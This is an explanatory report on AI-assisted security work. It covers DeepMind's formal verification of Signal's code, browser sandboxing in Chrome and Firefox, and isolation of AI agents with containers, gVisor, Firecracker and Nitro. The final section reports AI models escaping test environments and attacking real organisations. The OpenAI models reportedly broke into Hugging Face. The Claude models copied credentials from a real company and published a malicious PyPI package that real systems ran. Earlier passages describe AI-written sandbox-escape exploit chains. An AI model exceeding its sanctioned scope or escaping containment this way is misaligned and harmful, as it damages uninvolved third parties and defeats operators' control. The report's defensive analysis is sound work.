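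The encryption code is libsignal, Signal's open-source library. The team compiled version 0.105.4 into a small command-line program with the standard Rust compiler. The program contained about 560 kilobytes of code, or 140,000 instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones. AlphaProof Code then worked in four stages.

People first decided what the program should guarantee, then guided an AI agent in turning these goals into precise statements in Lean. Antipov reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped at this stage. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that people reviewed every specification.

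The second requirement is a mathematical model of the processor, like the RISC-V model used in Anthropic's no-crash proofs. It turns "the program rejects a bad signature" into a statement about how 140,000 instructions affect the contents of memory.

A team of Gemini agents then wrote the proofs without supervision. At the last stage, a gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the specification people had approved. Like comparator, this check stops an agent from proving a slightly different theorem, but the gatekeeper could still accept an invalid proof if the kernel had a flaw like the one behind the false Collatz proof.

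The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof for ten theorems, although DeepMind's launch post, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The higher count works out at about 46 lines per instruction, not far above the 33 in Anthropic's project, although these ten theorems establish much more. Five people directed the work over four weeks, which is about five person-months if they all worked full time, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's own proof. However, the team could draw on earlier human analyses of Signal, and DeepMind has not disclosed what the computing cost. According to VPNLab, Google described the method as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could scale to all the world's software.

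The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that only people check. There are 250 lines of proof for each of these trusted lines, which is a good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully. The seL4 kernel's abstract specification had 4,900 lines. EconoTimes reports that the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for closer human review, which helps only if they flagged the parts that needed it.

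Even specialists often make mistakes in definitions. While working on the proofs, the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the Triple Ratchet's predecessor. None was a flaw in Signal's code. Several groups could guard against such mistakes by writing the definitions independently and comparing them. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* gives a separate account of the handshake. Lean (2026), the organisation that develops the language, describes Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's Rust source code.

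### Putting two old bugs back

AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it examined. To test whether the specifications were strict enough to detect a flaw, the team put two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into copies of the program. Antipov reports that the first made the program save a session in an unsafe state, and the second broke the check on a public key when two users reconnected.

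In both cases the agents proved that the faulty program violated a security theorem. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the older code "could not be formally verified". The result is stronger than that, because proving the guarantee false shows that the agents didn't merely get stuck.

The test also shows the value of proving theorems about code. Signal's design requires the public-key check, so a proof about the design would have remained true even though the program left users vulnerable.

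Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the team knew about both in advance. According to EconoTimes, each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems. The test therefore shows that the symbolic theorems can catch real mistakes, but it doesn't show this for the computational theorems, whose definitions are harder to get right.

### What an attacker could still use

The proofs are about a test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They do not cover group chats, people who use several devices, or the Signal apps for Android and iPhone. VPNLab reports that the researchers expect the results to apply to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased confidence in the code's privacy protections, which seems a fair claim for proofs about a test program.

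The exclusion of key generation may matter more than it seems, because every theorem assumes that the keys are random. If a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could reproduce the keys and read everything, even though the theorems would still be true.

The proofs also don't cover side channels, which have affected this type of cryptography before. Bhargavan's slides list KyberSlash, an attack on implementations of Kyber, the scheme from which the American standards agency NIST developed ML-KEM. Some implementations took slightly longer to divide certain secret numbers than others, so an attacker who measured the time could recover the secrets even if the code computed all the right answers.

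WhatsApp, Google Messages and Facebook's Messenger use versions of Signal's protocol, but the theorems do not automatically apply to them. Antipov cites independent research from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp's web version. Antipov also notes that an attacker can sometimes link an extra device to somebody's account and receive their messages without breaking any encryption. This attack uses the kind of multi-device feature that the proofs do not cover.

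### If the mathematics is weaker than expected

Further verification could address bugs in the test program, the compiler or the apps, but not the assumption that the underlying problems are hard. The computational theorems all show that messages are safe if these problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are mainly because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed, and AI adds many more attempts.

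On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are faults in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and correcting a program cannot remove them. The companies said they had promptly reported the findings to the American government and that the public faced no immediate threat.

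No scheme is publicly known to be affected. The companies named none, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, but the companies said that the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

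They want everyone to move faster to the post-quantum standards, which replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families behind most key exchanges and signatures today. That advice would make little sense if the flaw had nothing to do with either family. But this is an inference, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement neither confirms nor rules out a problem with elliptic curves.

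It is also hard to judge how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the National Security Agency, in its own statement, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, issued a notice saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a weakness may seriously threaten secrets that must be kept for 20 years without endangering an online purchase made this week. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. Outsiders cannot check this while the findings are secret.

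A well-designed protocol like Signal's can guard against this kind of uncertainty. Suppose, as the worst plausible case, that someone could solve the elliptic-curve problem on an ordinary computer. They could compute *DH*₁ to *DH*₄ from recorded traffic, but *SK* also depends on *SS*, which ML-KEM protects. The session key would stay secret as long as ML-KEM and the KDF remain secure. DeepMind's symbolic theorem about a future quantum attacker is therefore relevant even if nobody ever builds a large quantum computer, because the argument uses the quantum computer to break the elliptic curves, and a mathematical discovery would do the same.

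The other guarantees would fare worse. Any computational theorem that assumes the elliptic-curve problem is hard would remain true but give users no assurance. Signal's identity keys are also elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker who could break them quickly enough could sign a false set of keys in Bob's name and impersonate him to Alice. Mixing in ML-KEM would not prevent this, because it protects the secrecy of a conversation with the real Bob but does not verify his identity.

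Replacing a weak cryptographic scheme takes much longer than installing a software patch. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, have brought their own migration forward from "several years out" and still do not expect to finish before the first half of 2027. New cryptography also cannot protect traffic that somebody has already recorded. Signal conversations that began before the 2023 handshake had only elliptic curves to protect the exchange of keys. If those curves turn out to be weak, anyone who stored the encrypted messages may be able to read them.

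## Browser sandboxes

Formal verification protects people who run verified programs, but a browser has to run unverified code from almost every website, and some websites belong to attackers. Browser makers therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes take over the part of the browser that displays web pages, and they try to limit what the attacker can reach from there. Chrome has worked this way since 2008, which has given attackers good reason to look for ways to escape the sandbox.

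### How Chrome confines a web page

Chrome's engineers treat code inside the sandbox as malicious almost from the moment it starts, according to Chromium's *Sandbox*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome. The sandbox depends on processes, which are running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. On Windows it works roughly like this:

1. The browser process, which has the user's normal rights, starts a separate page process to read and display a web page. It sets the rules for the page process beforehand and cannot change them while that process runs.
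2. Windows gives every process a token, a record of whose rights it has, and consults the token whenever the process tries to open something. Chrome removes the page process's privileges and disables its group memberships. As Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained, Windows then checks each request twice, once against the ordinary token and once against a much shorter list. Hardly any file on the computer passes both checks.
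3. Further restrictions stop the page process from starting other programs, reading the clipboard, using the network directly or sending messages to other programs' windows.
4. A filter blocks all system calls (requests to the kernel) that go to the part of Windows responsible for windows and graphics. That part may have flaws, but the page process cannot call it to exploit them.
5. When the page process needs something it cannot open itself, it asks the browser process, which acts as a broker. The broker compares the request with the rules, then either carries it out and returns the result or refuses.

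The page process also checks the rules before asking the broker, but only to save time. An attacker who controls the page process can skip that check, so security depends on the broker's own check.

The trusted computing base is large. The page process can still call much of the Windows kernel, and a flaw there may let an attacker bypass the broker. Chromium's engineers also warn that antivirus products can open a way out of the sandbox by inserting their own code into other processes.

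These measures protect the computer from a web page, but not one website from another if both share a process. Chrome therefore added site isolation, which puts each site in its own process. However, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* that all addresses ending in google.com count as one site. A malicious page hosted on sites.google.com might then share a process with a visitor's Google files or payments.

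### Sandboxes inside one process

A page process contains dozens of libraries for images, fonts, sound and video, most of them written in C by outside developers. A flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole process. Site isolation does not help when a trustworthy site displays a malicious picture from elsewhere. Narayan and colleagues found that over 93 per cent of the 500 most popular websites load images, fonts or other media from another source.

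Giving every library its own process would use a lot of memory and require programmers to restructure the code that uses it. Firefox instead uses a tool called RLBox, which isolates a library without moving it to another process. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) describes how it works. Firefox's build system first compiles the library into WebAssembly, an instruction format designed for running compiled programs safely in web pages. It then translates the WebAssembly back into C and compiles that with the rest of Firefox. The resulting code cannot jump to arbitrary parts of Firefox or use memory outside one region.

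The memory restriction comes from how WebAssembly represents addresses. The library refers to a memory cell by a 32-bit number *i*, counted from the start of its region. If the region begins at address *b*, the processor accesses

*b* + *i*, where 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 2³² − 1

No value of *i* can reach beyond a 4-gigabyte stretch of memory. The sandbox either reserves that whole stretch for the library or checks *i* against the size of the library's region. The library can still overrun one of its own arrays, but it will damage only its own data. An attacker who takes over an image library this way can change how some pictures look and perhaps read others from the same source.

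The results that the library returns are harder to control. For example, an image library may return the number of bytes that Firefox should skip. If Firefox uses that number without checking it, a malicious library can make Firefox itself access the wrong memory. RLBox marks every value from the sandbox as untrusted, and Firefox won't compile until a programmer has dealt with each one. Narayan and colleagues had made many such mistakes themselves and found a lot of them only after building RLBox. Their security argument still assumes that the programmers' checks are correct.

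In their tests, this kind of isolation slowed page loading by about 3 per cent and temporarily increased memory use by 25 per cent. Mozilla first isolated five libraries, including Expat, the XML library in which Anthropic's proof project later found a buffer overflow. If an attacker exploits a flaw like that in Firefox, the sandbox should contain the damage. Mozilla offered rewards to anyone who could escape the sandbox, even if they had not found a flaw in an isolated library.

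RLBox can do little to contain a compromised JavaScript engine, because an attacker who controls the engine can run any JavaScript on the page and so already controls the website the user is viewing.

### What a way out costs

Without a sandbox, one good flaw in the JavaScript engine would be enough to take over a user's account on the computer. Mozilla wrote in 2021 that attackers routinely chain two flaws to get around the sandbox. Recent chains are often longer. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed), describes two chains with three flaws each (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). In both, the attackers went from the page process to graphics software and then to the kernel.

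The review covers five flaws that helped attackers escape browser sandboxes in 2025. Google says that all of them depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip and that none was a general flaw in the sandbox. This slightly understates Chrome's part, because in the Windows case Chrome's own code for passing messages between processes lacked a check. Even so, attackers mostly exploited flaws in the trusted computing base, which suggests that the sandbox's restrictions are hard to break.

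Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the 90 zero-days that Google counted in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding.

The number of Chrome zero-days known to have been exploited each year has changed little since AI made exploits easier to develop. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 total at eight, and Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, reports that 2026 reached the same number on 10 November. Both totals exclude undetected attacks. Of the first five in 2026, one was in the code for page styling, two were in separate graphics components and two were in the JavaScript engine, according to SC Media's *Google releases emergency update for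 fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild*. The sixth was also in the JavaScript engine. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* notes that it let attackers run code only inside the sandbox, so they would have needed at least one more flaw to get out.

Rewards give another rough measure of the sandbox's value. The person who reported the sixth flaw received $1,000, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Google paid $250,000 for a full chain, from a web page to control outside the sandbox. The rewards are not strictly comparable, since the larger was for a complete working attack, but most of the difference was presumably for escaping the sandbox.

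AI is reducing the labour behind that price. The $250,000 went to XBOW, a security company that uses AI agents to look for flaws. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), written for the company, reports that a full Chrome exploit chain used to take a team of four six to nine months. XBOW's first submission took two months, and the submission that won the reward took six days and chained three flaws. XBOW has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Google did pay for the result. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that chained four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

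### Mozilla turns the models on Firefox

Defenders can also use AI to find browser vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its report *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 for a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla does not build exploits to confirm its ratings, so some of these bugs may not be exploitable in practice.

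Several of the bugs were sandbox escapes, which fuzzing is notoriously bad at finding. To look for them, Mozilla let the model assume that it had already taken over a page process. The model could rewrite any code running in that process, but had to escape without modifying the rest of the browser. It also found a way out of RLBox, through a gap in the checks on values that Firefox copies from the sandbox. Narayan and colleagues had assumed that these checks were correct.

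In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in Firefox's privileged process. Prototypes are the template objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing them by default so that nobody could alter them, rather than fixing each case separately. Its logs from 2026 show that the model tried this route many times without success.

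Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Hardening Firefox With Mythos*). In a later, more cautious account, Mozilla said that Firefox still has undiscovered bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort to harden Firefox, and few open-source projects could find that many contributors.

### Layers, repeated attempts and independence

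A small calculation shows why several weak layers can add up to a strong defence, and why cheap attacks undermine it. Suppose an attack has to break two layers. It breaks the first with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, and the two outcomes are independent, meaning that neither affects the other. The probability that both layers fail is

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂

If each layer fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, so *p* = 0.01. An attacker who tries *n* times fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the attempts are also independent. The probability of at least one success is therefore

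1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts (*n*) | Two layers (*p* = 0.01) | Three layers (*p* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A third layer of the same quality cuts the chance of success after 100 attempts from 63 to 10 per cent, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts raises it back to 63 per cent. When each attempt took specialists weeks or months, attackers could make only a few, so a couple of layers gave good protection. The researchers quoted by NYU say that some AI-powered attacks now cost less than a dollar. A serious attempt on a browser costs much more, but XBOW's six days suggest that this cost is falling too.

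The formula overstates the defender's advantage because it assumes that an attacker has to break both layers in the same attempt. In practice, an attacker who has broken the first layer can keep that exploit and work on the second, much as Mozilla's model started from a compromised page process. If each attempt on a layer has a one-in-ten chance of success, this takes 10 + 10 = 20 attempts on average, compared with 100 when both layers have to fail together. A defender can prevent this by finding and patching the first flaw before the attacker finds the second.

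Layers can also share a flaw. Mozilla's model detected that a page process could send Firefox's privileged process an image to decode, so a single flaw in the image decoder might have let an attacker both compromise the page process and escape it. If one flaw breaks both layers, the probability that both fail is 0.1, rather than the 0.01 it would be if they failed independently. The operating system's kernel is a bigger shared dependency, because a kernel flaw that the page process can reach may defeat the broker, site isolation and RLBox at once.

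Repeated attempts on the same code are not independent, which helps the defender. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the code contains a flaw a given model can exploit, and that if it does, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. A single attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success overall. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 63 per cent. Here it is only about 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the code contains no flaw the model can exploit.

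A search of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside browsers, followed this second pattern. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's maintainers searched the code with AI for three weeks and found 11 security flaws. Returns diminished after the first week, and the third week produced nothing new. But maintainers have to search again when a better model appears or the code changes, and browsers change all the time. One Chrome release in September 2026 fixed 230 vulnerabilities (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*).

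### Proving the sandbox correct

Making more attempts doesn't help an attacker break through a layer with a sound proof of security. Memory confinement suits proof well because its specification is short: the program never reads or writes outside its region. One proof also covers every program run in the sandbox.

Researchers have verified different parts of such sandboxes. vWasm is a verified compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. WaVe is a verified runtime, the code that carries out a sandboxed program's requests to open files or use the network. Another approach is to check the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler. *Isolation Without Taxation* (LeMay, Garg and colleagues, 2021) presents VeriZero, a checker that inspects a compiled program in seconds, and proves that any program VeriZero accepts meets the paper's safety conditions. If a compiler mistake makes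 a program violate those conditions, VeriZero rejects it.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, proved a checker for Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), which confines ordinary machine code on 64-bit Arm processors. LFI reserves one register for the start of the region, *B*, which is always a multiple of 2³², and the program may never change it. A second reserved register holds the address for nearly all memory accesses. The program can set this register only with an instruction that takes any number *x*, keeps its last 32 bits and adds them to *B*:

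address = *B* + (*x* mod 2³²)

The result lies between *B* and *B* + 2³² − 1 whatever *x* is. An eight-byte read starting at the last address would still extend past the end of the region, so LFI leaves the addresses on both sides of the region empty, and any access there stops the program.

The checker compares each instruction with a list of permitted ones and ignores their order, which makes the proof simple. Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote an invariant about the registers in about 20 lines. They showed that if the invariant holds before a permitted instruction runs, the instruction cannot access memory outside the region, and afterwards either the invariant still holds or the program has stopped. As with the loop invariant in the no-crash proofs, this covers runs of any length. Arm instructions are 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion possible instructions. A 160-core computer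 checked them all in about 20 hours for each of LFI's two versions and found no bugs in the checker. Earlier versions of LFI had permitted instructions that changed registers in ways its designers had not expected.

The theorem doesn't cover race conditions or LFI's runtime, so a program that stays in its region might still cause the runtime to do something harmful. The theorem also relies on the mathematical model of the processor and the automatic solver that checked each instruction being correct. The same method would not work directly for LFI on x86, where the list of permitted instructions is too long to check one by one.

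Formal verification can miss bugs if its model is not updated when the code changes, as happened with Wasmtime. Two of the flaws that AI found in Wasmtime in April 2026 were critical and could let a program escape the sandbox. One was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, in a set of translation rules that researchers had formally verified. Version 32 of Wasmtime had changed the rules, but nobody had updated the model used in the proof. When the team updated it, the verification flagged the bug. The maintainers are now working to run the verification on every change, which would have caught this bug before release. Wasmtime is written in Rust, but this did not prevent the bug because Rust's safety rules do not apply to the machine code that Wasmtime generates.

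Firefox's version of RLBox also depends on unproved tools, including Clang, a C compiler built on LLVM, which had many bugs in the Csmith study. A proof of confinement would remove that worry, but it would not have prevented the escape from RLBox that Mythos Preview found, because the library stayed in its region and Firefox accepted a value it should have rejected. These guarantees don't cover side channels, which Narayan and colleagues excluded from the start. A proof of this kind would not protect a website from a flaw in the browser's own JavaScript engine either, and that engine contained at least three of the eight Chrome flaws that attackers exploited in 2026.

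## Virtual machines and containers around AI agents

Chrome can refuse a web page almost everything on the computer because the page needs so little, but an AI agent that writes software needs far more. It runs commands, installs packages, starts programs it has just written and often uses the network. Nobody can list in advance the few actions such an agent should be allowed, so companies usually give it what looks like a complete computer and try to control what that computer can reach.

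Researchers keep finding flaws in the software that isolates AI agents. But in the tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its models attacked real organisations without exploiting any such flaw, because somebody had left the network open.

### Four kinds of boundary

A container is a group of ordinary programs to which the kernel shows a separate set of files, processes and network connections. The programs an agent runs in a container still send their system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the host (the computer that runs the containers). The container's settings can block some of the several hundred system calls in Linux, but useful programs need many of them. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call may gain control of the host and every other container on it. A container can reach a very large amount of kernel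 code, even though much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that any given machine lacks. The advantage of containers is that they start in a fraction of a second and run at almost full speed.

That trade-off looks worse now that agents can write kernel exploits. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview combined known flaws in the Linux kernel into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, in less than a day and for less than $2,000. Those flaws already had patches, but new flaws keep appearing. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that gave any user full control of most Linux systems released since 2017. Microsoft confirmed the next day that attackers were using them. ShivamNayak11, in *Dirty Frag*, reports running the exploit inside a virtual machine, which contained it. ShivamNayak11's company sells virtual machines for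 AI agents, so the test is weak evidence, but the result is expected because full control of a virtual machine's kernel gives an attacker no control over the host's.

gVisor, from Google, keeps the container but puts a substitute kernel in front of the real one. It is a user-space kernel, which means that it runs as an ordinary program without a kernel's privileges. When the agent's program asks to open a file, gVisor intercepts the request, handles as much of it as possible in its own code, and asks the host's kernel only for the rest. It needs a much shorter list of system calls than the agent does, and a filter blocks all the others. An attacker therefore usually needs a flaw in gVisor, which is written in the memory-safe language Go, and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. The cost depends on the program. Pure calculation runs at nearly full speed, while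 a program that opens thousands of small files takes the detour every time.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor isolates its memory using tables that only the host can change. On Linux, the host runs virtual machines using KVM, a part of the host's kernel that controls the processor's virtualisation features, and a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that simulates the disk, network card and other devices. The traditional monitor, QEMU, can simulate a huge range of hardware and has well over a million lines of C. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, wrote Firecracker to replace QEMU for small, short-lived jobs. Firecracker simulates only a handful of devices and had about 50,000 lines of Rust when AWS published its design in 2020. According to AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software*, a Firecracker machine starts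 in about 150 milliseconds.

Cloud companies can also give a customer a whole physical machine, an option that the design paper *Firecracker* mentions. An attacker then has no shared kernel or monitor to exploit, but can still use the network and may be able to alter the machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. The next user would inherit the altered firmware.

| Boundary | What code inside can reach | What has to be correct | Cost |
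|---|---|---|---|
| Container | the host's kernel, through many system calls | a large part of the host's kernel | very little |
| gVisor | a substitute kernel, then a few host system calls | gVisor and a smaller part of the host's kernel | slow for programs that make many system calls |
| Firecracker | KVM and a few simulated devices | KVM, Firecracker, the host's kernel and the processor | about 150 milliseconds to start, plus memory for a second kernel |
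| Separate machine | the network and the machine's firmware | the firmware and network equipment | a whole computer, slow to prepare and often idle |

Sharing a processor also exposes customers to side channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a compromise for EC2, the company's service for renting virtual machines. Customers may share a computer, but AWS assigns processor cores so that different customers never share the small caches closest to a core. This gives customers some of the protection of separate machines at a lower price.

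### Flaws in the virtual machine layer

Attackers long concentrated on the simulated devices. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, found that most of the disclosed flaws, and all of the publicly available exploits, affected QEMU and not KVM. KVM exposes much less code to the guest, the software inside the virtual machine, but it is part of the host's kernel, so an attacker who gains control of it controls the whole host. A monitor such as QEMU is an ordinary program and can itself be sandboxed.

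Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) describes Januscape, a KVM flaw of this sort that became public in July 2026. Kim also found this flaw, which is 16 years old and which an attacker can trigger entirely from within the guest. It threatens x86 hosts that run strangers' virtual machines and let those guests run virtual machines of their own. Most agents don't need this nesting, and turning it off removes the exposure.

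Firecracker's own sandbox is a companion program called the jailer, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking out of the guest and into Firecracker. The jailer also had a flaw that could lead to host files being overwritten, according to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (January 2026).

Rust prevents many of the memory errors found in QEMU, but not all. A monitor has to read and write the guest's memory at raw addresses, and Rust allows this only in code marked "unsafe", which the compiler does not fully check. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the unsafe code of a monitor used in production. The flaw let a malicious guest write out of bounds into the memory of the monitor's process on the host, which made it easy to crash the monitor. The researchers thought the flaw might form part of an exploit chain, but the model failed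 to produce a working exploit.

Anthropic withheld the project's name because the flaw had no patch yet, and its page still omitted the name in mid-July. It did publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence, so that anyone can check that the evidence it later releases matches.

The project was very probably Firecracker. On the day Anthropic published its findings, AWS disclosed a flaw in Firecracker that let a guest write outside permitted memory (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026), and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. The consequences also match those Anthropic described. The guest could crash the monitor, and might be able to run code on the host under further conditions, such as an unusual guest kernel. Anthropic described its flaw as unpatched while AWS was already offering corrected versions, but same-day publication would easily explain the discrepancy. Neither company's announcement connects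 the two, so this is an inference.

The flaw was in an optional way of connecting devices that is off by default, and AWS says that none of its services were affected. If that is right, the practical damage was small. An attacker needed administrator rights inside the guest, but many agents would already have them, because people often grant agents those rights so that they can install software.

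### What Amazon has proved

AWS had been proving properties of Firecracker for years before this flaw. It uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust code automatically. An engineer writes a short test program, called a harness, and leaves its inputs unspecified. Kani translates the harness and the code it calls into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input breaks the stated property. A solver then either finds such an input or shows that none exists.

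Loops limit this method. Kani normally copies out a loop's body a fixed number of times, so checking ten passes guarantees nothing about the eleventh. The developers' paper *Kani* describes how engineers can avoid this limit by stating what each function requires and delivers, which lets Kani prove results without a fixed bound. Someone has to write those statements, although the developers had an AI assistant draft some.

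Kani (2023) reports on a seven-month collaboration that produced 27 harnesses for Firecracker. They take about 15 minutes and run on every code change, which avoids the lapse that let a bug into Wasmtime's verified compiler rules. The harnesses cover parts of two components. The first is the rate limiter, which restricts how much disk and network traffic a guest can generate so that one customer cannot slow down others. Its behaviour depends on the system clock, which makes ordinary tests unreliable. The second is Firecracker's implementation of VirtIO, the standard way for a guest to exchange data with its simulated devices. AWS checked this code against a section of the standard.

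Kani exposed six bugs, five of them in the rate limiter. The most significant of these five was a rounding error that let some guests exceed their allowance by up to 0.01 per cent. AWS reports that the sixth, in the VirtIO code, let a guest crash Firecracker at start-up. None of the bugs let a guest escape its virtual machine, so the project's main value probably lies in ruling out worse mistakes in the same code. It did not rule out the 2026 flaw, which was in the newer, optional part of the VirtIO code. Either no harness covered that part, or the harnesses that did checked for something else.

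AWS has proved much more about its Nitro system, which runs EC2's virtual machines. The original virtual machine monitor, the Nitro Hypervisor, enforced isolation but also contained device drivers and business logic, and AWS had not designed it to be formally verified. AWS therefore moved the isolation into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one. John Rushby proposed this separation of decisions from enforcement in 1981, and the seL4 kernel has a similar design.

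Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the proof, which the engine's developers wrote in Isabelle. The engine uses a restricted form of Rust that leaves out features too hard to reason about. The developers wrote a specification for each operation. For example, if a guest's virtual processor issues a request to switch itself on, it must already be on, so the engine has to return a particular error code and change nothing else. The proof also shows that each operation finishes and never breaks memory safety.

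Keeping secrets takes a different kind of theorem, called noninterference. Write *s* ~ *t* if an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart. The theorem requires, for every step that takes *s* to *s*′ and *t* to *t*′:

if *s* ~ *t*, then *s*′ ~ *t*′

Suppose a machine has one public number, which an observer can see, and one private number. Machine A has public 0 and private 1, while machine B has public 0 and private 0, so they look the same to the observer. Both then run the instruction "if the private number is 1, set the public number to 1". A's public number becomes 1 and B's stays at 0. The observer can now tell the machines apart and has learned the private number, so this instruction violates the theorem. In the cloud, the private number stands for one customer's memory and the observer for another customer. The engine must therefore, for example, wipe memory before giving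 it to a new customer.

Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the result with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". By the time the product went on general sale, the total had reached 330,000 lines, but AWS described their coverage more narrowly. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, writes that the proofs cover the requests needed to start, run and stop a virtual machine, and that AWS intends to extend them to the engine's other major components. Saidi's description is safer to rely on because it is later and more specific.

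The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. They also depend on locks, which stop two processor cores from changing the same data at once, and Mulligan's team proved those correct with other tools. seL4's proofs cover only one core, so the Nitro proofs go further for computers with several. But seL4's code and proofs are public, while AWS has so far said only that it plans to let third parties inspect Nitro's. The engine also works only with virtual machines that run on Graviton5, AWS's newest processor.

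Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering (2021) made a similar claim about SeKVM, a verified version of KVM built by university researchers. Amazon Science makes the more defensible claim that Nitro has the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. Only the engine is verified, so a bug in the rest of the hypervisor could still interrupt a customer's work, even if it could not expose the customer's data.

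### Tests that reached real organisations

None of these proofs restricts what a virtual machine does with its own network connection. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the first results, which were six runs in which a model had attacked a real organisation, out of 141,006 in which a model might have had internet access.

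All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside company, Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system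 to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the application as real.

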